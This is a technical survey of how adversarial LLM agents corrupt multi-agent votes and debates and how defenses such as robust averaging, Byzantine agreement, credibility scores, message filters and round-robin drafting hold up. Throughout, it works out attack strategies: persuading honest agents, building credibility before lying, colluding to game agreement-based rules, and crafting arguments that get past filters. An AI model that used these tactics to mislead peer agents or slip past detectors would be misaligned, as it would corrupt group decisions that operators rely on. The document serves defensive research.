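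No average can help when the agents' scores or probabilities leave out the decisive fact. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of a cable order in which one agent knows which connector the customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely connector types, both agents correctly report a 50% chance of a match, whichever type they have seen. They learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, but can settle the question by telling each other the connector types.

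Chu and Shen tested a larger version of this task with 60 combinations of orders and products. The best method of combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers. When a fixed rule instead forwarded the underlying facts to a model that made the decision, all 60 answers were correct. The two Qwen models in the test reported their probabilities exactly, so the errors came from reducing the evidence to probabilities.

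Reported probabilities can be enough to recover the exact answer when each agent has independent evidence about the same thing. In another task, three agents each had a sensor that was right 70% of the time, and combining their reports with the correct formula gave the exact answer. Starting from even odds, three reports of a 0.7 chance of a fault combine to 0.93, whereas any average of them is 0.7.

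The formula adds up the evidence from all the reports, which makes it very vulnerable to a liar. If a fourth agent falsely reports a probability of 0.0001, the combined probability falls from 0.93 to about 0.001. The median of the four reports would still be 0.7. A designer could limit how extreme a report may be, but this would also limit an honest agent with conclusive evidence.

Differences between honest agents can be worth keeping. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting system that gives all agents the most relevant documents and divides the rest among them. On two sets of questions, the system improved the Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts, by 13.2% and 17.6% over the strongest alternative. Dividing the evidence kept the agents from simply following one another. But it can also spread out the honest forecasts, which makes false ones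 harder to recognize.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found this problem in written proposals. They converted each proposal into a point that represents its meaning and measured its angle from the centre of the group. To keep 90% of the honest proposals, a filter would have to accept angles of up to 0.99 radians. The attacks, which kept the group's verdict but corrupted the reasoning, typically lay at 0.58 to 0.85 radians, so the filter would usually let them through. A stricter output format cut the spread of the honest proposals by a factor of about twenty, which made the attacks stand out. The result is about text rather than scores, but any filter that rejects distant reports depends on honest reports being close together.

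Trusting the best-informed agent does not always work either. In the object-tracking experiments by Yan and colleagues, no group had a correct majority before the agents shared what they knew, so a robust rule applied to those first answers could not have found the truth. But sharing also let a lying witness mislead the others. Grok-4.5 had the most correct majorities when everyone was honest but the fewest when the witness lied, a fall of 79 percentage points.

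A number far from the rest is therefore a reason to ask for evidence, preferably evidence that another agent can check at its source. In the bridge example, the other eight agents could read the inspection report themselves. If only the outlier can see the evidence, the group has to decide how much to trust that agent, which it can't work out from any average of the scores.

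## Why counting rules fail once honest agents are persuaded

Every voting rule and robust average can withstand only a limited number of false reports. For example, a head count of 31 votes on two answers returns the right one as long as no more than 15 votes are wrong. An adversarial agent and an honest agent it has persuaded cast the same vote, so both count toward that limit if the rule uses only final answers.

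### The effective corrupted count

If a group contains A adversarial agents, and they have converted K honest agents to their answer, the rule faces an effective corrupted count of

F_eff = A + K

In a group of fixed size, an adversary and a converted agent each count once toward K, because each takes the place of an agent that could have voted correctly. Honest agents that reach the same wrong answer on their own also reduce the number of further wrong votes the group can tolerate, but K excludes them because they would have made the same mistake without an adversary.

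A designer who plans only for hostile members (A) overlooks the honest agents who end up with the false answer (K). In Huang and colleagues' ten-agent discussions, one adversary left about four of the nine honest agents with its false answer, so a rule built to tolerate one false vote in ten would have faced about five.

### Losing votes round by round

K can grow for as long as the discussion lasts. Suppose that H honest agents all start with the right answer. In each round, every honest agent that still holds it has the same probability c of adopting the adversaries' answer, and no agent ever switches back. After t rounds, the expected count is

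F_eff(t) = A + H(1 − (1 − c)^t)

In a group of N agents, the expected number of right votes falls below half once t exceeds

ln(2H/N) / (−ln(1 − c))

The table applies this to 28 honest and 3 adversarial agents, with a conversion rate of 10% per round. The last column assumes that agents convert independently.

| Round | Honest agents still right | Effective corrupted count | Chance that the majority is wrong |
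|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 3 | 0% |
| 1 | 25.2 | 5.8 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 22.7 | 8.3 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 20.4 | 10.6 | 2% |
| 4 | 18.4 | 12.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 34% |
| 6 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 59% |

The formula gives 5.6 rounds, so the majority fails at round 6, even though the group started with only three false votes, well under the limit of 15. Detecting all three adversaries and excluding their votes would delay the failure by only one round, because the remaining 28 agents would still produce a wrong majority at round 7. Halving the conversion rate to 5% would delay the failure to round 12.

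The fixed rate is a simplification. In Huang and colleagues' groups, most of the damage came in the first few rounds, and an agent was much more likely to adopt the false answer when several honest peers already held it. Some agents also recover. An evaluator who has measured belief retention can replace (1 − c)^t with the measured R(t).

Independent conversion is a stronger assumption, because all the agents may read the same persuasive message. In the extreme case, the message converts either every honest agent or none of them. The average number of conversions by round 3 could still match the table's 7.6 out of 28, but the majority would be wrong in 27% of debates instead of 2%.

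### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The classic argument for large groups is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters err independently. If the number of voters is kept odd, adding voters then raises the majority's chance of being right, which approaches 1.

Keeping voters apart is not enough to make their votes independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but voters still share evidence, concepts and methods, and these common causes make their errors coincide. A false message that every agent reads has the same effect, even if the agents then vote in private.

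For example, suppose that on a fifth of questions, all the agents have read a misleading message. Each agent is right 30% of the time on those questions and 90% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 78%. The table compares a majority vote of these agents with a majority vote of agents that are also right 78% of the time but err independently.

| Agents | Independent errors | Shared misleading message |
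|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 82.1% |
| 9 | 97.1% | 81.9% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

Increasing the size of the misled group from three agents to 101 makes it slightly less accurate. The misleading message makes each agent more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is more likely to be wrong in a larger group. Without the message, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

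Analysing the two sets of questions separately restores independence but breaks the theorem's other assumption, that every voter is right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension. Accounting for more of the causes that voters share makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it more likely that some of the resulting situations mislead most voters.

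### The effective size of a group

The effective-votes formula that Kohli applied to nine model judges measures this loss. It comes from the variance of the share of wrong votes. If n agents each err with probability e, and r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, this variance is

e(1 − e)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors, it would be e(1 − e)/n. The correlated group's vote share therefore varies as much as that of an independent group with

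n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members. In the example with the misleading message, r is 0.34, so nine agents have an effective size of 2.4. Adding more can never raise it above 1/r, or about 3. The figure is only a rough guide to accuracy, because groups with the same average correlation can err together in different patterns.

The effective size of Kohli's panel could not exceed about 2.6, however many similar judges joined. The first five judges provided 90% of what all nine did. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94% of the items. It was right on 72.0%, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

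Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each one's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the method could use the correct answers. None of these judges had talked to one another or faced an adversary, so persuasion would add to correlation that was already high.

### Choosing a threshold when errors coincide

A designer can also change how many approvals a decision needs. Li and Hai (2026) studied this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions.

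In Li and Hai's basic model, each agent's judgment combines a factor that all agents share with one of its own. The latent correlation ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the common factor. It is usually higher than r, which compares only right and wrong outcomes. If each agent is right with probability p, above one half, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

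where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Openly available models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. At p = 0.8, that leaves an error rate of 14%, compared with 20% for a single agent. Repeated samples from one model were nearly identical, with a median ρ of 1.00, and a vote over three of them gained almost nothing.

Requiring unanimity also protects less than one might expect. Suppose five agents each wrongly approve a bad case 25% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would approve it about 0.1% of the time. With ρ at 0.6, the model gives about 5%. Li and Hai point out that when errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a sign of a shared mistake.

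They then chose thresholds using half of the items and tested them on the other half. Their loss score combines wrongly approved bad cases and wrongly rejected good ones, weighted by how serious and how common each is. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold based on how serious each error is, while assuming independence, lowered this to 52.50, and accounting for correlation lowered it to 50.77.

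Most of the improvement therefore came from considering the costs, although the two methods chose different thresholds in about 41% of cases. The correlations also came from ordinary errors. An adversary that makes agents share a new error changes these correlations, so a threshold tuned on clean runs may be wrong under attack.

### Buying votes or causing a common error

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compare false votes and shared errors by what they cost an attacker. Their setting is a marketplace where AI agents do paid work and a committee of evaluators decides whether to release the payment. Each evaluator deposits a bond b, release takes t approvals, and an evaluator that approves bad work loses its bond with probability at least q. An attacker that buys votes has to cover these expected losses, so each successful attack costs on average at least

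t × q × b

With five required approvals, a 50% chance of a penalty and a bond of $100, the total expected penalty is $250, so an attack that would gain $200 isn't worth the money.

The attacker can instead get honest evaluators to make the same mistake. Let C_err be the average cost of doing this successfully, which could be little more than the cost of writing a convincing false report. The attacker doesn't have to bribe the evaluators, so the bond doesn't affect this cost. If C_err is $50, raising the bond to $1,000 brings the cost of buying the votes to at least $2,500, but the cheapest attack still costs no more than $50. An attack that combines a few bought votes with a few induced errors needs a separate model, which Sun and colleagues do not develop.

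Larger bonds also have side effects. A persuaded evaluator may lose its bond for an honest mistake, and if the system penalizes only wrong approvals, evaluators have a reason to reject good work. For subjective tasks, it may be impossible to prove that a vote was false, so q could be close to zero.

If a larger committee requires more approvals, an attacker must corrupt more votes, but size alone can't rule out a common error. Sun and colleagues construct a committee in which all members share a single judgment with probability r and otherwise judge independently. If each member errs with probability e, the whole committee errs together with probability at least r × e, whatever its size. For an error rate of 20% and Kohli's correlation of 0.391, this lower bound is 7.8%.

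### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Developers who want to protect a group from hostile members often turn to Byzantine agreement, a family of protocols from distributed computing. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, introduced the name in 1982. Their generals surround a city and must coordinate by messenger, but some are traitors who may tell one general to attack and another to retreat. When a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, a solution must satisfy two conditions:

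- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

With ordinary messages, loyal generals can be sure of agreeing on a plan only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. Among three generals, a lieutenant may hear "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from the other lieutenant, and be unable to tell which of them is lying. A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants repeats the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants see the same three versions and make the same choice. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds requirement.

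Neither condition requires the order to be good. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from leading the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define "bad". They argued that in a majority vote between two options, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither option could be called bad. This argument does not apply to factual questions, because an answer can be wrong even when honest agents are divided over it, and persuasion can create that division.

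A converted agent is still loyal in this sense, because it follows the protocol and reports its answer truthfully. The group of 31 has three traitors and the protocol can handle up to ten, so even after round 6 it would guarantee that the honest agents agree. But if they follow the majority of all 31 votes, their shared answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The effective corrupted count measures the threat to a correct answer, whereas the threat to agreement depends only on the adversaries. In debates where every agent reads the same transcript, the protocol adds little, because an adversary can't send different agents conflicting messages.

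A group can certify an answer that most of its honest members reject. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found such a case in their own agreement protocol. Five of eight honest agents found the evidence for a claim insufficient, while three thought it supported the claim. Two adversaries voted "support", which made the vote 5 to 5. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for that verdict. Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevented this. Jo and Park describe a related problem in systems that vote on one leader's proposal, where a majority can accept a mediocre answer without considering better ones.

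### Filtering out extreme values

Some agreement protocols have each agent discard suspicious messages before it updates its own position. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a simple version in which agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each honest agent sorted the proposals, dropped the f highest and the f lowest, and chose its next proposal after seeing the rest. The theory requires N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the number of agents and B is the number of adversaries.

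The adversaries tried to pull fifteen honest copies of a small Llama model toward opposite ends of the range. Each result below covers ten runs at one randomness setting, with f equal to the number of adversaries.

| Adversaries | Honest agents agreed, no filter | Honest agents agreed, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 100% |

Both groups were well within the theoretical limit. The limit guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and a language model told to move toward the others may not follow one. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) likewise attributes most failures to agents never settling on a number rather than settling on an invalid one.

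Part of the filter's benefit is unrelated to adversaries. In a test without any, dropping the six highest and six lowest proposals raised agreement from 60% to 100%, probably because the agents saw a narrower range of numbers. The adversaries, who did not know about the filter, were also easy to exclude because they proposed extreme values. Anand and Pappas note that a smarter adversary could propose values within the honest agents' range.

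No number was right or wrong in this game, so it measured only agreement. The same filter can do harm when there is a right answer. Suppose the true value is 40, and two adversaries have persuaded five of eight honest agents to report 20, as they do. With f = 2, the filter drops two of the 20s and two of the 40s, so the correct reports go from three of ten to one of six. Like the robust averages, a filter that removes extreme values does not correct a shift that most honest agents share.

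### Letting each reader judge the messages

For written answers, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* replaces position on a scale with quality. Its method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours in the network.
3. It scores every answer it receives, using its own model and ignoring any confidence that the sender reports.
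4. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it allows for.
5. It writes a new answer after reading the remaining ones with their scores, and may keep its old answer.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. With seven agents and six rounds, the method takes 91 model calls, compared with 49 for a debate without scoring.

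Filtering also removes connections, which could split the group into isolated parts. The network should therefore be (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. Information can then still spread from some agent to all the others after each agent has ignored F neighbours.

The team compared SAC with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on agents' reported confidence. The adversaries gave answers from a weaker model and always claimed full confidence. The table shows how often the majority of honest agents was right after six rounds in fully connected groups of seven. The HMMT-25 groups had four honest agents and three adversaries. The other groups had four stronger honest agents, two weaker ones and one adversary.

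| Test and stronger model | Reported confidence | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| 30 common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| HMMT-25 competition problems, GPT-5.6-sol | 10.0% | 93.3% |

SAC clearly did better, but the comparison doesn't show that the filtered discussion was worth having. On HMMT-25, each of the four honest agents had solved every problem alone, so a vote on first answers would have scored 100%, even with three false votes. Discussion could only lower that score, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* reports a small loss even with SAC. On the 100 mathematics problems, the stronger agents' average accuracy fell from 81% to 78%, while the weaker agents' rose from 26% to 34%.

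The method also depends on how well each reader can judge an answer. If no more than F neighbours are unreliable, every answer that survives the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The reader assigns these scores, so a false argument that convinces it can pass the filter. An overconfident agent may also discard correct answers and remain wrong.

These adversaries repeated poor answers and did not adapt their arguments to the other agents. In November 2026, Ju and colleagues reported tests against a persuasive insider that had cut honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. Three filters, including SAC, raised accuracy only to between 32% and 46%, while training the honest agents to resist persuasion raised it to 68.8%.

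## Rules that use answers given before and during discussion

Counting only the agents' final answers leaves out most of the record of a debate, including their earlier answers and any history they have on other questions. Rules that use this record can limit persuasion, but most of them also limit honest correction.

### Sealing the first vote

The simplest of these rules counts only first answers. Each agent sends its answer to a collector before it reads any message, the collector rejects later changes, and the most common answer wins. Discussion can still help explain the result but can't change it.

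In the nine-agent example, the sealed vote stays 6 to 3 for the right answer however many agents the adversaries persuade afterwards. False votes still count, so six adversaries would overturn the honest agents' 6 to 1 majority. Sealing stops an adversary from waiting to see which wrong answer is most common, but colluders can agree on one in advance. It doesn't protect against a forged document that the agents read before they vote.

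Relying on the sealed vote taken before discussion also discards genuine corrections. Suppose only three of the seven honest agents start with the right answer, and one of them has a proof that convinces the other four. A final vote would favour the right answer by 7 to 2, but the sealed vote favours the wrong answer by 6 to 3.

How much accuracy a sealed vote loses depends on the task. It loses little when debate doesn't change the expected belief in the right answer, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. In Hao and colleagues' honest groups, sealing the vote would have lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. But in Yan and colleagues' object-tracking task, where each agent had seen only some of the moves, a sealed vote would have failed every time.

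### Mixing first and final votes

A designer can compromise by giving the final votes a weight w and the first votes the rest:

score = (1 − w) × first votes + w × final votes

Each persuaded agent then moves the margin between two answers by 2w votes instead of 2. If the right answer starts with a lead of m votes, the adversaries have to persuade more than m / (2w) agents to overturn it. With a lead of 3 and equal weights, they have to persuade four agents, compared with two under a final vote.

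The same formula applies to corrections. If a group starts with three right answers and six wrong ones, two agents must be corrected for the right answer to win a final vote, but four for it to win under the equal mix. Any w that makes persuasion harder makes correction harder by the same factor. Hussain and Nielbo found a similar trade-off for instructions that make agents resist their peers.

Comparing the two counts may be more useful than combining them. If the first and final votes have different winners, the system can send the question to a person or a stronger model to determine whether the agents learned something or were misled. This adds work for every question where discussion changed the result, and it misses attacks in which false votes decided both counts.

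### Free-MAD's score for changed answers

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Free-MAD*, score the whole debate. The inputs are every agent's answer in every round, and the steps are as follows:

1. Each first answer earns 20 points.
2. If an agent keeps its answer in round k, that answer earns 20 / (k + 1) points.
3. If it switches, the old answer loses 25 / (k + 1) points and the new one gains 30 / (k + 1).
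4. The answer with the most points wins, and a random draw settles ties.

A new answer scores higher than a retained one because Cui and colleagues treat a switch as a sign that the agent has found a mistake. To make this assumption more plausible, one version of Free-MAD warns agents about malicious peers, asks them to name specific errors and forbids them to change an answer because the majority disagrees. Dividing by k + 1 reduces the effect of later rounds, when agents have read more and may be more likely to conform.

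With two answers and one round of discussion, these points give the same result as a weighted mix with w = 0.625. The table compares the rules in the nine-agent example. Each cell gives the right answer's votes or points first.

| Honest agents persuaded | Final vote | Equal mix | Free-MAD, one round | Sealed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 to 3 | 6 to 3 | 180 to 90 | 6 to 3 |
| 1 | 5 to 4 | 5.5 to 3.5 | 157.5 to 105 | 6 to 3 |
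| 2 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 4 | 135 to 120 | 6 to 3 |
| 3 | 3 to 6 | 4.5 to 4.5 | 112.5 to 135 | 6 to 3 |

Free-MAD still selects the right answer when the adversaries persuade two agents, but not when they persuade three. Even with two, if the persuaded agents keep the wrong answer, its points overtake the right answer's in round 4, although no other agent has switched.

An adversary gains nothing by pretending to be persuaded. If it starts with the right answer and switches after one round, it gives the wrong answer a net advantage of 7.5 points, compared with 30 if it backs the wrong answer throughout. An honest agent that has been persuaded is more useful to the adversary, because the rule counts that agent's switch as evidence.

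In tests with one round of discussion, ordinary instructions and a head count gave an average accuracy of 54.1%. The new instructions alone raised this to 55.7%, the scoring rule alone to 61.4%, and both together to 64.4%. Most of the gain came from the scoring rule, perhaps partly because it breaks ties, which are common in groups of three or four. None of the four combinations was a vote on first answers, so it isn't clear whether discussion improved accuracy.

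The team's security test provides little evidence about persuasion because no agent lied. The test cut half of the agents off from their peers' messages, which lowered the accuracy of ordinary debate by up to 20% but barely affected Free-MAD. Cutting off messages also protects agents from wrong answers, and in some cases Free-MAD did slightly better under this attack. The rule adds little computation, since it needs only arithmetic on answers that the debate already produces.

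### Credibility scores

Other rules use an agent's record on earlier questions. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a score between 0 and 1. After the agents have talked, a coordinator model combines their answers, taking the scores into account. A judge model then grades the group's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution c to it. The new score is

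credibility × (1 + ηcr)

where η is the learning rate, which Ebrahimi and colleagues set at 0.1, and the contributions add up to 1. An agent that did much to produce a bad answer loses the most credibility. The judge reads the discussion and can see who changed whose mind, so the score can penalize persuasion as well as false votes. It does so only afterwards, though. On the current question, an agent with a good record that has just been misled keeps its full weight.

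In the main tests, three of five agents were adversarial. With Qwen2.5-7B on school arithmetic, credibility scores raised the coordinator's accuracy from 65% to 75.5%. Accuracy also rose for most other combinations of model and test, but in one case it fell by 7 points. On university mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with the scores stayed near 31% with one to four adversaries, while accuracy without them never exceeded 24%.

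A plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring on the arithmetic questions, even when most of the agents were adversaries. This was possible because the adversaries sometimes gave up their wrong answers during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that better-trained adversaries might behave differently.

The method also depends heavily on the judge. When Llama-3.2-3B replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic fell by 54%. Each question also needs two calls to the judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a judge good enough to grade every answer might do better answering the questions itself.

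### Blocking agents during the debate

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) acts sooner, giving each protected agent a small model that scores messages as they arrive. Feng and Pan trained the model on more than 100,000 pairs of good and bad responses from simulated attacks. In every round, the protected agent ranks its peers by score, adds the lowest k to a blacklist and ignores them for the rest of the debate.

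The blacklist can stop a false argument before the agent uses it, including one that a persuaded honest agent repeats. It covers only messages, so the final count needs a separate rule for the blocked agents' votes. The method always blocks the k lowest-ranked agents, even if everyone is honest.

Feng and Pan tested groups of five honest and three adversarial agents over three rounds. Under the persuasion attack by Amayuelas and colleagues, average accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.90 by the third round. Under the AutoInject attack, which was not in the detector's training data, it rose from 0.74 to 0.86. Without an attack, accuracy was 0.97 to 0.98. Scoring the messages added about 5% to the running time.

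The paper's summary reports a detection rate close to 100% within two rounds, but the detailed results show 85.9% to 92.1%, depending on the test. The detector missed 9% to 14% of adversaries and wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents. If the misses are independent, at least one of three adversaries goes undetected in 25% to 36% of debates. Feng and Pan argue that the method would also withstand adversaries that imitate good answers or introduce errors gradually, but they did not test this.

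### Earning credit and spending it later

An adversary can build up a good credibility score and use it later, which SentinelNet prevents by scoring each message afresh. Suppose five agents each start with a credibility score of 0.2, and one is an adversary that answers honestly at first. It writes the most useful messages, so the judge gives it a contribution of 0.4 and each of the others 0.15. After 41 correct group answers, its score is about 1.00 and the others' are 0.37.

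After 41 honest answers, the adversary starts to lie. If it persuades one honest agent, a vote weighted by credibility goes to the wrong answer by 1.37 to 1.10, whereas an unweighted vote would go to the right one by 3 to 2. Each success lowers the adversary's score by 4% and the honest agents' scores by 1.5%, if the contributions stay the same, so the attack works 12 times before persuading one agent is no longer enough.

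An adversary that waits before lying may lose no credibility when a lie fails. The reward is positive whenever the group answers correctly, so even an agent that argued for the wrong answer gains a little credibility unless the judge scores its contribution at zero or less. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test an adversary that waits, but the adaptive adversary that defeated the warm-up trust scores of Abedini and colleagues used this strategy.

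*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) also gives a proof for a simpler system, a forecaster that averages two experts' predictions and reduces an expert's weight whenever that expert is wrong. One expert is honest and right with probability μ. The other knows every outcome in advance and wants the forecaster to fail.

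If the malicious expert has to plan all its lies before the first round, the forecaster's long-run average error is 1 − μ, the same as if it had followed the honest expert alone. A malicious expert that can react to its current weight can do more harm by lying when its weight is high, then telling the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake and its own weight recovers.

For example, suppose μ is 0.8, both experts start with half the weight, and a wrong prediction halves an expert's weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A successful lie lowers the malicious expert's weight from 1/2 to 1/3, and one mistake by the honest expert restores it. The forecaster's average error rises from 0.20 to about 0.227. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy by the malicious expert can raise it above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here. They also show that an adaptive version of the weighting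 rule resists such an expert better.

A system can limit this attack by checking the current answer as well as the agent's record. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a weight based on each agent's record, then adjusts it for the apparent quality of the current answer and any signs of manipulation. It also caps the total influence of agents that run the same model. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy averaged 61.95% under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative.

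This average covers seven kinds of attack, only two of which involve building up a reputation first. MiniRep also measures quality partly by how much an answer agrees with the others. If the discussion has already persuaded many agents of a wrong answer, their agreement raises that answer's measured quality.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule that needs no track record. Each agent privately gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The rule chooses the answer whose actual share exceeds its average predicted share by the most.

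Suppose nine agents say whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. Six say Sydney and expect 90% of the group to agree. The three that say Canberra know that Sydney is a common mistake, and expect 70% to choose it. On average, the agents predict 83% for Sydney, but only 67% choose it. Canberra gets 33% of the votes, more than the 17% they predicted, so it wins despite having half as many votes as Sydney.

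The rule works here because the agents that know the truth can also predict the error. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites evidence that people who choose an answer expect it to be more common than people who choose a different answer do. Predictions therefore contain information that the votes lack.

They also give an adversary a second thing to falsify. If two of the six agents that say Sydney are adversaries and predict that nobody else will say it, the average prediction for Sydney drops to 63%. No vote has changed, so Sydney's actual share is still 67%, but it now exceeds the average prediction and Sydney wins. If the rule used the median prediction, 70%, Canberra would win again.

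False votes are a more basic problem, because honest agents don't expect them. Suppose that in the usual 6 to 3 split, the six agents with the right answer expect 80% of the group to agree with them. The mistaken honest agent and the two adversaries predict 60% for the right answer. The average prediction is 73%, above the actual 67%, so the wrong answer is surprisingly popular and wins, though a head count would have chosen the right one. Using the median prediction doesn't help, because it is 80%, which is also above 67%.

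The agents have to make their predictions before discussion, because once they have read one another's answers, they can predict the shares almost exactly and no result is surprising. Like a sealed vote, the rule is then immune to later persuasion but misses any corrections made during discussion. Unlike a sealed vote, it also needs a prediction from each agent.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted the surprisingly popular rule to language models. They estimated the models' predictions from how often the models' answers coincided on other questions, rather than asking for predictions directly. In a simulation with four agents and two possible answers, the rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote. They argue that the rule was designed to correct biases shared by human crowds, and that capable models have less of such bias.

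In their small example of how the rule fails, two agents are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two reliable agents always agree, so the rule discounts their agreement as expected and picks the guessers' answer.

Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the prediction and asked what each agent's answer would have implied about the others if that answer had been different. This inverse rule picks the right answer in the tied case and scored 90.5% in the simulation. With four real models, it raised accuracy on MMLU from 89.3% to 90.0%.

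None of these tests included an adversary, and the inverse rule seems poorly suited to handling one. It favours agents that agree predictably, and colluders can easily arrange to agree. Suppose two honest agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, while two colluders always match each other but are right only half the time. The honest agents agree 68% of the time and the colluders 100%. When the two pairs disagree, a head count ties, and the inverse rule chooses the colluders' answer. The theory behind the rule assumes that agents err independently, so it doesn't cover this case.

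### Taking turns on one draft

*The Consensus Trap* goes further and uses the reasoning itself. This gets around the majority barrier, which applies only to rules based on final answers. In round-robin reasoning, the agents write one answer together:

1. The first agent starts to reason about the question and stops after at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. The next agent reads the unfinished draft and continues it from exactly that point.
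3. The agents keep taking turns in a fixed order until the draft reaches an answer.
4. The group produces several drafts this way, five in the main tests, and takes the most common answer.

An honest agent can correct a mistake before the draft reaches a conclusion, and every later agent reads the correction. The method doesn't require knowing which agents are honest.

*The Consensus Trap* compares round-robin reasoning with a vote over five separate answers. As in the paper's other tests, the corrupted agents had a private hint that favoured one wrong answer. The table lists percentage accuracy for separate voting first and round-robin reasoning second. AQuA is a set of algebra word problems.

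| Model and test | 2 of 5 corrupted | 3 of 5 corrupted | 4 of 5 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, object tracking | 93.0, 94.5 | 0.8, 89.1 | 0.0, 65.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AQuA | 77.8, 79.0 | 11.1, 68.5 | 3.7, 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, AQuA | 81.2, 64.1 | 17.2, 54.7 | 9.4, 35.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, object tracking | 86.7, 88.3 | 71.9, 73.4 | 48.4, 43.8 |

Across five models and six tests, round-robin reasoning was 25.1 percentage points more accurate on average when most agents were corrupted. When only one or two were corrupted, the average difference was 0.1 points, but that average includes some large losses, such as a 17-point drop for Qwen on AQuA. Round-robin reasoning also beat a two-round debate by 21.1 points with a corrupted majority and by 5.3 points with a corrupted minority.

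The paper gives a condition under which an honest minority can prevail. Let R be the least that an honest turn reduces the error in the draft, on average, and D the most that a corrupted turn increases it. The draft improves over a full cycle of turns if the share of corrupted agents is below

R / (R + D)

A group of two honest and three corrupted agents can withstand the corruption if 2R > 3D, where R is how much an honest turn repairs and D is how much a corrupted turn damages. If R is twice D, the corrupted share must stay below two-thirds, so a group of five can withstand three corrupted agents but not four.

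To check whether this is realistic, the researchers stopped Llama's drafts between turns on 32 AQuA questions and measured how strongly the text favoured the right answer over the planted one. In groups with three corrupted agents, an honest turn raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.352 on average, while a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.047. A full cycle of turns therefore raised them by about 0.56. The corrupted agents may have done little damage because they had to continue text that already contained sound reasoning.

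These averages support the condition but don't prove that it held, because R and D are worst cases. If R and D equaled these averages, even one honest agent among five could make progress. Yet with four corrupted agents, accuracy on AQuA was only 46.9%. A draft can improve on average and still end with the wrong answer, and several corrupted turns in a row may do more damage than the same turns spread out.

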